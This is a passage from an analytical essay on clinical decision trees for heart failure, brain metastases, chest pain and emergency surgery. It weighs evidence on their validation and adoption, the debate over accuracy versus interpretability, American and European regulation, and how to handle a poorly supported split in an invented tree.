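| Blood urea nitrogen | Died, American registry | Died, Brazilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Below 43 mg/dL | 2.7% | 10.1% |
| 43 mg/dL or more | 9.0% | 33.3% |

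Patients with high urea died about 3.3 times as often as the others in both places, but both death rates were nearly four times as high in Brazil. A physician there could have used the tree's first split to identify the patients at greater risk, but the tree's death rates would have been far too low for both groups. The higher rates are unsurprising because the Brazilian hospital specialises in advanced heart failure and the study ran during the pandemic without excluding patients with COVID-19.

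Systolic pressure did not separate the Brazilian patients further, but this is weak evidence against the lower splits because the numbers were small. Only 46 patients died, and judging by the reported percentages, at most about 80 had high urea.

By contrast, *The ADHERE classification and regression tree model overestimates mortality rates* (2007) reports fewer deaths than the tree predicted among 700 patients in two drug trials, perhaps because drug trials tend to leave out the sickest patients. In *SOFA score and short-term mortality in acute decompensated heart failure*, Wajsbrot and colleagues report that the tree also did poorly among more than 3,000 Israeli patients, with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.75 for a points score from the American Heart Association.

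None of this has much harmed the tree's reputation. Wajsbrot and colleagues write that the 2022 American heart failure guideline suggests using it, and *Prognostic Models in Heart Failure* places it among the earliest and most widely used models for acute cases. A journal for family physicians also reprinted it, in *Predicting Mortality Risk in Patients with Acute Exacerbations of Heart Failure*. So physicians have had plenty of chances to see the tree, but we know of no count of how many use it for a patient. Wajsbrot and colleagues also point out that researchers have rarely studied whether such risk estimates change patients' outcomes.

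### Brain metastases

Cancer specialists have used another learned tree for decades, though mostly without following its branches. In the 1990s, radiosurgery, which aims a concentrated dose of radiation at a small target, showed promising results against brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain. Laurie Gaspar and colleagues wanted to know how much of this was due to the treatment and how much to physicians selecting healthier patients. To form comparable groups, they grew a tree from the records of 1,200 patients in three trials that the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group ran between 1979 and 1993. Their paper's title, *Recursive partitioning analysis (RPA) of prognostic factors*, uses another name for growing a tree.

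The program had 21 variables, three of them about treatment. The researchers turned the resulting tree into three classes, for which *Treatment of Brain Metastasis from Lung Cancer* gives these median survival times:

| Class | Patients | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| I | Karnofsky score of 70 or more, under 65, original tumour controlled, no metastases outside the brain | 7.1 months |
| II | Everyone else | 4.2 months |
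| III | Karnofsky score below 70 | 2.3 months |

The Karnofsky score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well patients manage daily life. At 70 they can look after themselves but can't work.

Any oncologist can explain every condition in this table, so the scheme has no equivalent of the potassium split. Its weakness is that class II groups very different patients. A patient who meets all the conditions for class I moves to class II on turning 65, joining an 80-year-old with a Karnofsky score of at least 70 whose cancer is growing throughout the body.

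Gaspar tested the classes in *Validation of the RTOG recursive partitioning analysis (RPA) classification for brain metastases* (2000), and other groups tested them repeatedly. *Prognostic indices for brain metastases*, a 2009 review, lists validations in patients with breast cancer, lung cancer and melanoma, among others, and calls the scheme the most widely used index of the preceding decade. But the class did not predict survival among 113 patients with four or more brain metastases (*Recursive partitioning analysis (RPA) class does not predict survival*).

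The classes also affected treatment, or at least recommendations about it. *Utility of a prognostic assessment tool to predict survival following surgery* describes how aggressive surgery was reserved for class I patients, who seemed most likely to benefit. This use is questionable because the tree predicts survival, not benefit from surgery. The records came from trials of radiation schedules and of drugs that make tumours more sensitive to radiation.

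Later indices replaced the classes for practical reasons. Clinicians were using the number of brain metastases to plan treatment, but the classes ignored it. Clinicians also found it hard to judge consistently how far the cancer had spread in the rest of the body. One group tried to improve the scheme by dividing class III into three, but nobody else adopted the change. The Graded Prognostic Assessment of 2008 introduced a points score that included the number of metastases. It was easier to use and left less to the physician's judgement. These advantages probably mattered more than greater accuracy, because the new score and the old classes both separated patients well in data from 1,960 trial patients. Its successors have separate scores for different original cancers, because the factors that predict survival differ between cancers such as breast cancer and melanoma.

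The old classes have not disappeared. *Surgery for brain metastases*, from 2022, still compares them with two later scores in surgical patients.

### Chest pain

In 1988 Lee Goldman and colleagues published a tree for deciding which patients with chest pain should go to a coronary care unit, where staff can monitor and treat a heart attack. They learned it from 1,379 patients at two hospitals and tested it on another 4,770 at six hospitals. It identified 88 per cent of heart attacks, the same as the physicians, and correctly ruled out a heart attack in 74 per cent of the other patients, compared with 71 per cent for the physicians.

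Medical Algorithms' *Protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department* gives the whole tree, which has 14 leaves. At the root is the question of whether the electrocardiogram (ECG) shows new signs typical of a heart attack. Of the patients with such signs, 75 per cent were having one. The last splits are on a branch for patients without them, whose pain began less than 48 hours ago and spreads to the neck, left shoulder or left arm, and who have no history of heart disease. The physician asks four questions in order and stops as soon as one rules out coronary care:

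| Finding that ends the questions | Heart attacks in that group |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 2% |
| Pressing on the chest reproduces the pain | 1% |
| Pain also spreads to the back, abdomen or legs | 8% |
| Pain is stabbing | 2% |
| None of these (admit to coronary care) | 17% |

These questions are easy to explain. For example, pain that can be reproduced by pressing on the chest usually comes from the chest wall, and pain that spreads to the back or legs suggests a cause other than a heart attack. But the third group doesn't fit the protocol's rule, which is to admit patients whose risk is at least 7 per cent. With later patients included, 8 per cent of this group had heart attacks, but the protocol still keeps them out of coronary care.

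A reader can find a worse fault only by comparing two branches. If the pain does not spread to the neck or left arm, the physician checks the ECG for subtler changes that suggest a poor blood supply to the heart. Patients with such changes go to coronary care, and 26 per cent of them had a heart attack. If the pain does spread, the protocol does not include this check. A 38-year-old with these changes would therefore be admitted if the pain stayed in the chest but not if it spread to the left arm, although physicians regard spreading pain as the worse sign. The data probably contained too few young patients of this kind for the program to split them further. As in the education rule for dementia, each question is sensible by itself, so a physician who simply followed the path would have no reason to notice that the combination is not.

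Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested whether the protocol's estimates changed what physicians did. For five weeks, staff put each patient's estimated risk and a recommendation on flowsheets and stickers for the physicians to read. After a two-week break they withheld the information for five weeks, and they went through this cycle six times, with 1,921 patients in all:

| | With the estimates | Without them |
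|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 52% | 51% |
| Admitted to coronary care | 10% | 10% |
| Average stay | 4.9 days | 4.9 days |
| Average cost | $7,822 | $7,955 |

The estimates changed nothing, even for patients at low risk, where they should have saved the most. Some of the same researchers had earlier attached a chest-pain rule to the back of the emergency department's forms. Physicians reported looking at it for 115 of 252 patients, and said it had changed one decision. Senior physicians looked at it least. Physicians usually ignored the rule because they were confident in their own judgement or lacked time, rather than because they didn't understand it.

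Eleven years after the protocol appeared, Qamar, McPherson and colleagues (1999) found in *The Goldman algorithm revisited* that it still worked but that hospitals had not widely adopted such protocols. The protocol identified all 137 heart attacks among 200 patients whom physicians had admitted with a suspected heart attack, and it would have kept 33 of the other patients out of coronary care. Among 762 patients whom physicians had given another diagnosis, it caught 23 of the 27 heart attacks. Qamar and colleagues conclude that the protocol would save money, but they don't report how many of the remaining 735 patients it would have sent to coronary care by mistake. If it was more than 33, the protocol would have increased coronary care admissions overall.

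A related short rule, based on the ECG and three other findings, did change decisions when a large public hospital in the United States made it the standard of care after three months of testing and training. *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002) reports that the share of patients without major complications whom physicians kept out of cardiac beds rose from 21 to 36 per cent. After the hospital adopted the rule, the share was 38 per cent when physicians used it and 27 per cent when they didn't. Physicians also sent slightly more of the patients with complications to cardiac beds than before, but the confidence interval runs from 11 points worse to 39 points better, so the study can't rule out a loss of safety. The patients in the before and after groups were treated more than two years apart, and other things at the hospital may have changed in that time.

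Learning about a tool may change physicians' decisions even if they don't use it. In a small rural hospital, residents heard a talk about a chart for estimating the risk of heart disease, and their use of the coronary care unit fell sharply at least six months before they received the chart. When the trial began, giving them the chart only on alternate weeks made no difference. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) suggests that the talk had drawn their attention to the findings that mattered. If so, a simple tree could improve decisions without anyone following its branches, and this benefit couldn't be measured by counting how often physicians consult the tree.

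Goldman's protocol is now mainly of historical interest. It dates from before hospitals could readily measure the heart enzymes that help diagnose a heart attack, and Medical Algorithms suggests it only for places without such tests.

### Emergency surgery

POTTER (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) is a phone app that estimates a patient's risk of death and complications after an emergency operation. *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018) introduced the app. Its developers applied an optimal-tree method to American surgical records of about 400,000 patients from 2007 to 2013. One of them, Dimitris Bertsimas, later co-wrote the study of tree stability.

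*Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* describes an app that shows only the questions on the patient's path through the tree and recalculates the risk after each answer. This makes a very large tree practical to use at the bedside.

It also means that surgeons see very little of the tree. According to *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*, POTTER's trees have hundreds of splits and can be dozens of levels deep, so it is hard to understand how they arrive at a risk. If a tree has 400 splits and a patient's path has 15, the surgeon sees fewer than 4 per cent of them. We know of no description of the app that mentions a view of the whole tree. A surgeon could go back, change an answer and see how the risk changes, but would be unlikely to find a fault like the one in Goldman's protocol that way, because that requires comparing branches.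 The American College of Surgeons' *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025) nonetheless calls POTTER "a widely used interpretable artificial intelligence risk calculator", and it is interpretable in the sense that a person could follow any one path.

The same page states that POTTER predicts outcomes better than surgeons do. Two comparisons bear on this, and they disagree. In *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023), Mohamad El Moheb and colleagues gave 30 surgeons written descriptions of 150 real patients. Half of the surgeons used POTTER first. The table shows AUCs:

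| Outcome | Surgeons alone | Surgeons with POTTER | POTTER alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Bleeding | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.832 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.803 | 0.837 |
| Dependence on a ventilator | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.928 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.712 | 0.816 |

POTTER helped surgeons predict three of the five outcomes. For septic shock, the surgeons who used it were much less accurate than the other surgeons or POTTER alone. The likely explanations are chance or differences between the two groups of 15 surgeons. On every outcome, surgeons with POTTER were less accurate than POTTER alone, so their changes to its estimates made the estimates worse on average.

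Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators*, instead asked 17 surgeons in Pittsburgh to estimate the risks of patients they were about to operate on. For death, the surgeons' estimates had an AUC of 0.843 and POTTER's had 0.848. The surgeons predicted kidney failure better (0.801 against 0.722), and POTTER predicted abdominal infection better (0.625 against 0.514). POTTER may have had less of an advantage here because surgeons at the bedside know things that a written case leaves out, such as how long another hospital delayed the transfer. But with 23 deaths among 150 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

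POTTER has been tested more than most such models. *Augmenting decision making in acute care surgery* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies of learned models for emergency surgery, trauma and surgical intensive care, and only five had tested a model on outside patients after developing it. Much of the testing of POTTER comes from people with a stake in it. Bertsimas and three employees of Interpretable AI, a Boston company, co-wrote *Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk* (El Hechi, Maurer and colleagues, 2021). A Brazilian hospital has also tested the app on 194 patients, with good results.

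*The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator* reports that thousands of surgeons have downloaded the app, but downloads don't show whether surgeons used it repeatedly. Huckaby and colleagues write that the vast majority of surgeons at their own institution do not routinely use any risk calculator.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Surveys of emergency physicians give a better idea of how far apart knowing and using can be. The most familiar rules come from Ottawa, where researchers developed short checklists for deciding whether an injured patient needs a scan or an X-ray. Ian Stiell's group used recursive partitioning to help derive the Ottawa ankle rules, so these too are partly the product of a tree-learning program. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* collects the results of many surveys. For emergency physicians,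 the medians were:

| Rule | Had heard of it | Said they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle rules | 87% | 69% |
| Canadian C-spine rule (neck injuries) | 86% | 56% |
| Canadian CT head rule | 60% | 32% |
| Ottawa knee rule | 31% | 18% |

The two columns come from partly different surveys, so the gap between them is only approximate. Awareness also varied a lot by profession. In one survey, only 7 per cent of radiologists had heard of the head rule, though they interpret the scans.

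Physicians who say they use a rule may not actually follow it. *Clinical decision rules "in the real world"* (Jamie Brehaut and colleagues, 2005) surveyed Canadian emergency physicians about the ankle rules. Roughly 90 per cent said they used the rules always or most of the time when the rules applied, but only about 40 per cent said they based the decision to order an X-ray mainly on them. Fewer than a third could correctly recall what the rules contain. A physician who applies a half-remembered rule is using a different rule, which nobody has validated. Some may have looked the rules up instead, which physicians can now do on a phone. *Mobile Clinical Decision Tools Among Emergency Department Clinicians* (Quan, Stiell and colleagues, 2020) evaluated an app for this purpose.

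Brehaut's group later developed the Ottawa Acceptability of Decision Rules Instrument, a questionnaire that measures how far physicians say they accept a rule. Physicians rate, among other things, whether the rule is easy to use and remember, whether it would help their patients and whether it leaves out an important sign. A physician could give a rule the highest ratings without being able to explain every question in it or apply it correctly. Surveys can't measure correct use, because that requires comparing the patients' findings with what the physician did.

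These rules are also very easy to understand. To apply the ankle rules, a physician checks for tenderness over particular bones and whether the patient can take four steps. If fewer than a third of physicians remember such a simple rule correctly, few are likely to remember a puzzling threshold at the bottom of a tree.

### What best accounts for adoption

Physicians might adopt a tree because others have validated it, because it is convenient, because a respected body endorses it or because they understand it. The four trees compare like this:

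| | Validation | Convenience | Endorsement | Can a user explain the splits? | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Large, but mixed abroad | Three measurements | American guideline | Mostly | Reviews call it widely used |
| Brain metastases | Repeated, mostly good | Four facts | A national trials group | Yes | Leading index until about 2009 |
| Chest pain | Large and good | Up to eight questions | None that we know of | Mostly | Little |
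| Emergency surgery | Repeated, often by its developers | Phone app | Favourable notices from a surgical college | Only along one path | Thousands of downloads |

Convenience and endorsement are the explanations that best fit this record. Validation doesn't distinguish the chest-pain protocol from the others. Neither does understanding, since physicians could read all of that protocol and surgeons can't read all of POTTER. The brain metastases classes were replaced by a score that was easier to use but not clearly more accurate, which also favours convenience. But a convenient tree isn't necessarily a good one, as the COVID-19 tree shows with its three questions.

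The comparison is still weak evidence. Four cases are too few to separate four explanations, particularly since a professional body is more likely to endorse a tree that others have validated. These four trees are also well known partly because people used or debated them, and trees that disappeared after publication might show a different pattern. "Use" means something different in every row, and none of the rows is based on direct observation of physicians at work.

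The chest-pain studies come closer to showing what changes physicians' decisions, because they recorded what physicians did. Stickers with a risk estimate had no effect, while training and an official policy coincided with a clear change in decisions. Those studies used different rules at different hospitals, so the policy may have contributed less to the change than it appears. No one tested in either case whether the physicians could explain the rule.

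## Is it reasonable to rely on a rule that is only partly understood?

It can be reasonable to rely on a decision tree that nobody fully understands if it has predicted well for new patients. But a tree can predict well on average and still be wrong for the few patients who reach a particular leaf. Most of the published debate is about models that nobody can read, such as neural networks, so its arguments don't apply directly to one puzzling split in a readable tree.

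### Accuracy without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for valuing accuracy over explanation in 2019. London argues that medicine knows too little about causes for explanations to be a good guide. Physicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation. For years surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

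London concludes that physicians should judge a prediction model much as they judge a drug, by testing whether it works. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk unless the simpler model benefits them in some other way. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes London's view that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

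London also disagrees with the usual reading of the asthma rule. London objects only to using the prediction for an untested question, such as which patients could safely go home, and not to the prediction itself. Readable rules may encourage this misuse, because readers take the associations for causes.

If London is right, a physician doesn't need to explain the potassium split in the invented tree as long as it works, but nobody has shown that it does. Researchers tested aspirin itself on very large numbers of people, whereas the evidence for the potassium split comes from 40 patients. A closer comparison would be a drug trial with 400 patients in which 12 did unusually well. Few physicians would believe that the drug suits patients like those 12 just because it worked on average.

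Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, makes the same objection to London in general terms, arguing that a model's overall performance may not show whether it is reliable in an individual case. Grote adds that the results of drug trials carry over to new hospitals more easily than the accuracy of learned models does. For example, one system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade.

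### Models that people can check

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) considers a rule against deploying a black box, meaning a model too complicated or too secret to inspect, for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer would have to show that no readable model performs as well.

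Rudin argues that complicated models often have no real advantage when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. In Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 facts about each person. More inputs also create more chances for mistakes. If staff have a 1 per cent chance of entering each of 130 facts wrongly, 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

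Reading a model can also help researchers improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1 per cent. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, finding faults in the data and correcting them. Finding that the intensive-care rules were detecting breathing tubes was a similar discovery.

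London and Rudin disagree about which model to use only if the readable one predicts worse, and Rudin doubts that people often have to accept worse predictions to get a readable model. The diabetes data from Bastani and colleagues may be an exception, because the random forest predicted much better than an ordinary decision tree. But that tree was not necessarily the best readable model available.

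Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not of how the world works. The potassium split needs no further explanation in that sense, but a physician still has no reason to believe that the difference it shows is real. Rudin's argument therefore favours a printed tree over a black box, but does not support the tree's last split. Rudin also criticises greedy programs such as CART, which might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

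### Clinical credibility

Statisticians had asked for readable models long before neural networks became common in medicine. Wyatt and Altman (1995), in *Prognostic models*, wanted to know why physicians routinely used so few of the hundreds of models that researchers published each year. They blamed a lack of clinical credibility and a lack of evidence. The table applies some of their requirements to the invented tree:

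| Requirement | Does the tree meet it? |
|---|---|
| Physicians can easily obtain the data | Yes: two blood tests and a blood pressure |
| Physicians can easily calculate the prediction | Yes |
| No arbitrary thresholds | No: 4.4 comes from a gap between two patients |
| The structure is apparent | Yes |
| The predictions make sense to physicians | Mostly, but not the difference between the potassium leaves |
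| When the stated risk is 40 per cent, about 40 per cent die | Unknown in new patients |
| Researchers have tested it at another time and place | No |
| A trial shows that it improves practice or outcomes | No |

To illustrate an arbitrary threshold, they noted that a melanoma 3.9 mm thick is unlikely to have a very different outlook from one 4 mm thick. They thought physicians would use a printed tree more readily than a model that required a computer. They also gave a legal reason for readability. If a patient sues for negligence, they wrote, the law will treat the physician as a "learned intermediary" (someone who applies professional judgement between the product and the patient) only if the model's structure is apparent and its predictions make sense.

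Wyatt and Altman wanted both credibility and evidence, including controlled trials of what happens when physicians receive the predictions. The COVID-19 tree would have done well on most of their tests of credibility, but it failed at other hospitals.

### Whether accuracy reaches the patient

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate model doesn't necessarily improve anyone's health, because physicians have to interpret its output and act on it. Some research has found that people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Hatherley and colleagues say this is most common when people are experts, when they have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

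Some invented figures show how a less accurate model could do more good. Suppose 100 patients need urgent treatment:

| | Patients it flags | Warnings physicians act on | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Readable tree | 80 | 70% | 56 |

The argument is sound if physicians act more often on readable advice, but the evidence that they do is rather weak. Physicians ignored the chest-pain protocol although they could read all of it, and in recent experiments explanations raised clinicians' confidence more reliably than their accuracy. If physicians are more willing to follow a readable tree, they will also be more willing to follow it where its advice is wrong.

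Hatherley and colleagues expect some black boxes to benefit patients greatly, but they object to always putting accuracy first. Patients may be more inclined than philosophers to put accuracy first. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

They also distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is good. For a patient in the low-potassium leaf, the path through the tree fully explains the stated risk of 25 per cent, but nothing on the page justifies that figure.

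### What Grote says about simple models

*The Allure of Simplicity* defends interpretable models, but only conditionally. Grote doesn't think opacity is always a problem. Most clinicians couldn't explain how an ultrasound scanner works, but they use one safely. Opacity becomes a problem when it makes it harder to know whether a model will work on new patients, or to know when a clinician should overrule it.

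Grote compares three ways of dealing with this: adding explanations to a black box, relying on validation as London does, and building models that are interpretable from the start. Added explanations can misrepresent the model. Validation is essential, but it leaves clinicians with little to do except defer. Grote finds the third approach most promising because the models are simpler or include medical knowledge.

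Grote has more doubts about decision trees and regression models than about neural networks with interpretable parts. If a neural network performs extremely well on a clinical task, as some do with medical images, a tree is unlikely to perform as well.

Grote's main example is a network that reads mammograms by comparing a suspicious area with typical examples, which it learned partly from radiologists' markings. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that nobody had yet shown how it compared with an unrestricted network, or whether it reduced diagnostic errors.

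When accuracy and interpretability do conflict, Grote prefers a model whose behaviour is stable and reasonably well understood to one that usually performs extremely well but can fail badly. Grote accepts that this preference is partly a value judgement. It also depends on the assumption that interpretable models are more stable, which is not always true of trees.

The potassium split meets only part of what Grote wants from an interpretable model. A physician can see exactly which question to doubt, but would need to check it against medical knowledge before deciding whether to overrule it. Grote notes that medical knowledge is often too incomplete to separate real relationships from spurious ones. For the one patient in ten who reaches the potassium question, the tree may therefore be little better than a neural network at helping the physician decide when to disregard the prediction.

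### Trusting the tree and trusting the leaf

Suppose another hospital tests the invented tree on 1,000 similar patients. About 100 of them reach the potassium question, and about 30 end up in the low-potassium leaf. The table compares three possibilities for those 100 patients, assuming that 40 per cent of them die in each case and that the rest of the tree is exactly right:

| | Potassium matters as stated | Potassium is irrelevant | The effect is reversed |
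|---|---|---|---|
| True risk, potassium 4.4 or less | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| True risk, potassium above 4.4 | 46% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions, whole tree | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Deaths expected, whole tree | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths that occur | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| AUC, whole tree | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.740 |

The hospital could report an excellent validation even if the last split were backwards. The share of wrong predictions would stay the same because both potassium leaves predict survival. So would the predicted number of deaths, because the overestimate in one leaf offsets the underestimate in the other. The AUC would fall slightly, but with 1,000 patients its margin of error is about ±0.04, ten times the largest difference in the table.

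The hospital could look at the leaf separately, but 30 patients would give only a rough estimate of its risk. If eight of them died, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 44 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a risk of 25 per cent from one of 40 per cent, the hospital would need about 80 patients in the leaf, and so about 2,600 in the whole study.

Standard advice on sample size doesn't solve this. Wyatt and Altman asked for at least five to ten patients with the outcome for each variable in the model. A tree with three variables would need 15 to 30 deaths, or 75 to 150 patients at this hospital's death rate. Only two to five of them would be in the low-potassium leaf.

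Relying on the tree can therefore be reasonable for one decision and not for another. If the tree has validated well, a physician could reasonably treat high urea as a warning, because a quarter of all patients have it and the validation would have revealed an error there. It would be much harder to justify giving a patient less care because of a potassium level of 4.0. If the hospital offers intensive care at a risk of 30 per cent or more, the potassium split alone determines whether this patient gets it, but at a threshold of 20 per cent the split makes no difference because patients in both leaves get intensive care.

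### A system tested on outcomes

Screening for breast cancer offers a useful contrast, because researchers there tested the whole way of working. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, they randomly assigned each woman either to screening in which software helped radiologists read the mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

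| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | No more than without AI | |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 12% fewer, not statistically significant | |

Interim results had also shown a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Radiologists can't follow the software's calculations as they could follow a decision tree, but the trial doesn't require them to. The trial also addresses part of Hatherley and colleagues' objection, because its results reflect whatever the radiologists did with the software's output.

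This is much stronger evidence than there is for any of the learned trees for heart failure, brain metastases, chest pain or emergency surgery, but it doesn't prove that the women live longer. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may be ones that would never have caused harm, and the fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance.

The trial also reports averages, which could hide that the software does worse for some rare group of women, just as they would hide a bad leaf in a tree. A tree makes such a problem easier to find, because anyone can see which patients are in its smallest leaf and check them. A study of the infection tree as large as the Swedish trial would include about 3,200 patients in that leaf, easily enough to test the potassium split.

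### What American and European law ask

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The last is that the software is intended to let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how developers can meet this criterion. The FDA recommends that they:

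- state the intended use, users and patients
- list the inputs and explain why each is relevant
- describe in plain language how they developed and tested the model, including any groups of patients in whom its performance is untested or highly variable
- point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient

Software that fails the criterion isn't illegal, but it remains a device under FDA oversight.

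If physicians used an app built on the invented tree to decide on emergency treatment for a severe infection, the app would probably count as a device even if they could explain every split. The FDA doesn't accept that professionals can independently review advice for urgent decisions, because they are unlikely to have time. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse under pressure.

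For less urgent decisions, the answer is less clear. The FDA gives a potassium level of 4.0 as an example of ordinary medical information, so the input itself is unlikely to be a problem, but its relevance might be. In another FDA example, software that predicts heart disease remains a device if it also uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. A strict reader could say that a potassium threshold based on 40 patients also lacks established relevance. A more lenient reader could say the criterion requires a basis that professionals can review, whether or not medical theory explains it. On that reading, the developer could keep the split but would need to disclose how few patients support it and that nobody has tested it separately.

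The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which generally include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment before sale. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover a system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

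These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

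The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products in the second row. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes emergency triage of patients, so a triage tree might fall under the earlier date. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to another section of the Act's list of product laws, to make compliance easier for manufacturers.

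Neither European article requires a medical reason for every split. A readable tree should make its output fairly easy to interpret, and a physician can override the output by ignoring it. For the potassium split, the harder requirement to meet is understanding the system's limits. A physician who sees only "25 per cent" can't know that the figure comes from 12 patients, so a developer who leaves out the number of patients would have a weaker case under both American and European rules.

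## What should be done with a split that nobody can explain?

The invented hospital should remove the potassium split, give both groups the overall 40 per cent risk of the 40 patients it divides, and check potassium again when it has more patients. Other unexplained splits may need a different approach, because the options differ a good deal in cost and in how many patients they require.

### Removing the split

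The usual test is to remove the split and compare the two trees on held-out patients. Counting wrong predictions won't help here, since both potassium leaves predict survival. The Brier score is more sensitive because it uses the stated risks. It is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. For patients who reach the potassium question, the expected scores are:

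| | With the split | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium matters exactly as stated | 0.230 | 0.240 |
| Potassium is irrelevant | 0.250 | 0.240 |

Keeping a useless split does as much harm as removing a real one. For cases in between, let f be the true gap between the two leaves as a fraction of the printed gap of 21 percentage points. Then

loss from keeping the split = (1 − f)² × 0.0096

loss from removing it = f² × 0.0096

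The split therefore improves the predictions only if the true gap between the two groups is more than half the gap printed on the tree. That is doubtful, because the program chose the threshold that made the gap look widest.

The hospital can't settle this by holding out some of its own patients, because a fifth of the 400 would include only two or three from the smaller leaf.

Removing the split also increases demand for intensive care. If the hospital offers it at a risk of 30 per cent or more, another 12 patients in every 400 will go there. If the split was real, those patients have a risk of only 25 per cent. If it arose by chance, their risk is 40 per cent and keeping the split denies them intensive care, which most physicians would probably consider the worse mistake.

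### Showing how little supports it

A hospital that keeps the split can at least print "25 per cent (3 of 12 died, interval 9 to 53 per cent)". This requires only extra space, but it relies on physicians to consider the number of patients, and the interval does not account for the search for the best threshold.

A compromise is to pull the leaf's risk towards the average of its group, as if the leaf also contained some patients with average risk. If 3 of the leaf's 12 patients had the outcome and the group average is 40 per cent, adding 12 average-risk patients raises the stated risk from 25 per cent to (3 + 12 × 0.4) / 24, or 32.5 per cent. That changes the decision at a threshold of 30 per cent. The number of added patients is a judgement, so the hospital should choose it before seeing which patients it affects.

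### Learning the tree again

The hospital could also draw 400 patients at random from its 400, allowing repeats, learn a new tree, and repeat this many times. If the new trees rarely split on potassium in the same place, the split is easy to give up. If they often do, this is only weak support for the split, because each resample contains about 63 per cent of the original patients and an accident in the original data tends to recur. Even with the threshold fixed at 4.4, the gap would disappear or reverse in roughly one resample in twelve.

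Choosing another equally accurate tree is easy in this example, since the tree without the potassium split makes the same 72 errors. It can be much harder with real data, which may have many near-optimal trees. Heile and colleagues found one such tree in a dataset on bank customers, 264 in one on bicycle hire, 4,800 in one on customers who leave a company, and more than 3.5 million in a fourth. Nobody can read 4,800 trees, so a hospital would need to filter them first, for example by rejecting any tree with a leaf of fewer than 20 patients.

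A physician might then prefer a tree that uses creatinine instead of potassium. That tree could well be better, but if the physician chose it because it seemed plausible, its plausibility can't also be used to confirm the choice.

### Looking for more patients

Data from another hospital would be the best evidence. The researchers can search existing records for patients with a urea above 10 and a systolic pressure of at least 100, then count the deaths on each side of a potassium of 4.4, so they don't need a new study of everyone with a severe infection. They must not move the threshold to suit the new data.

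If the printed gap is real, about 190 such patients, drawn from about 1,900 with severe infections, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the two leaves. If the true gap is half as large, the same chance requires about 770 patients drawn from 7,700. Planning for the smaller gap is safer. A hospital that corrects potassium differently might get a different result even if the split was right where the program learned it.

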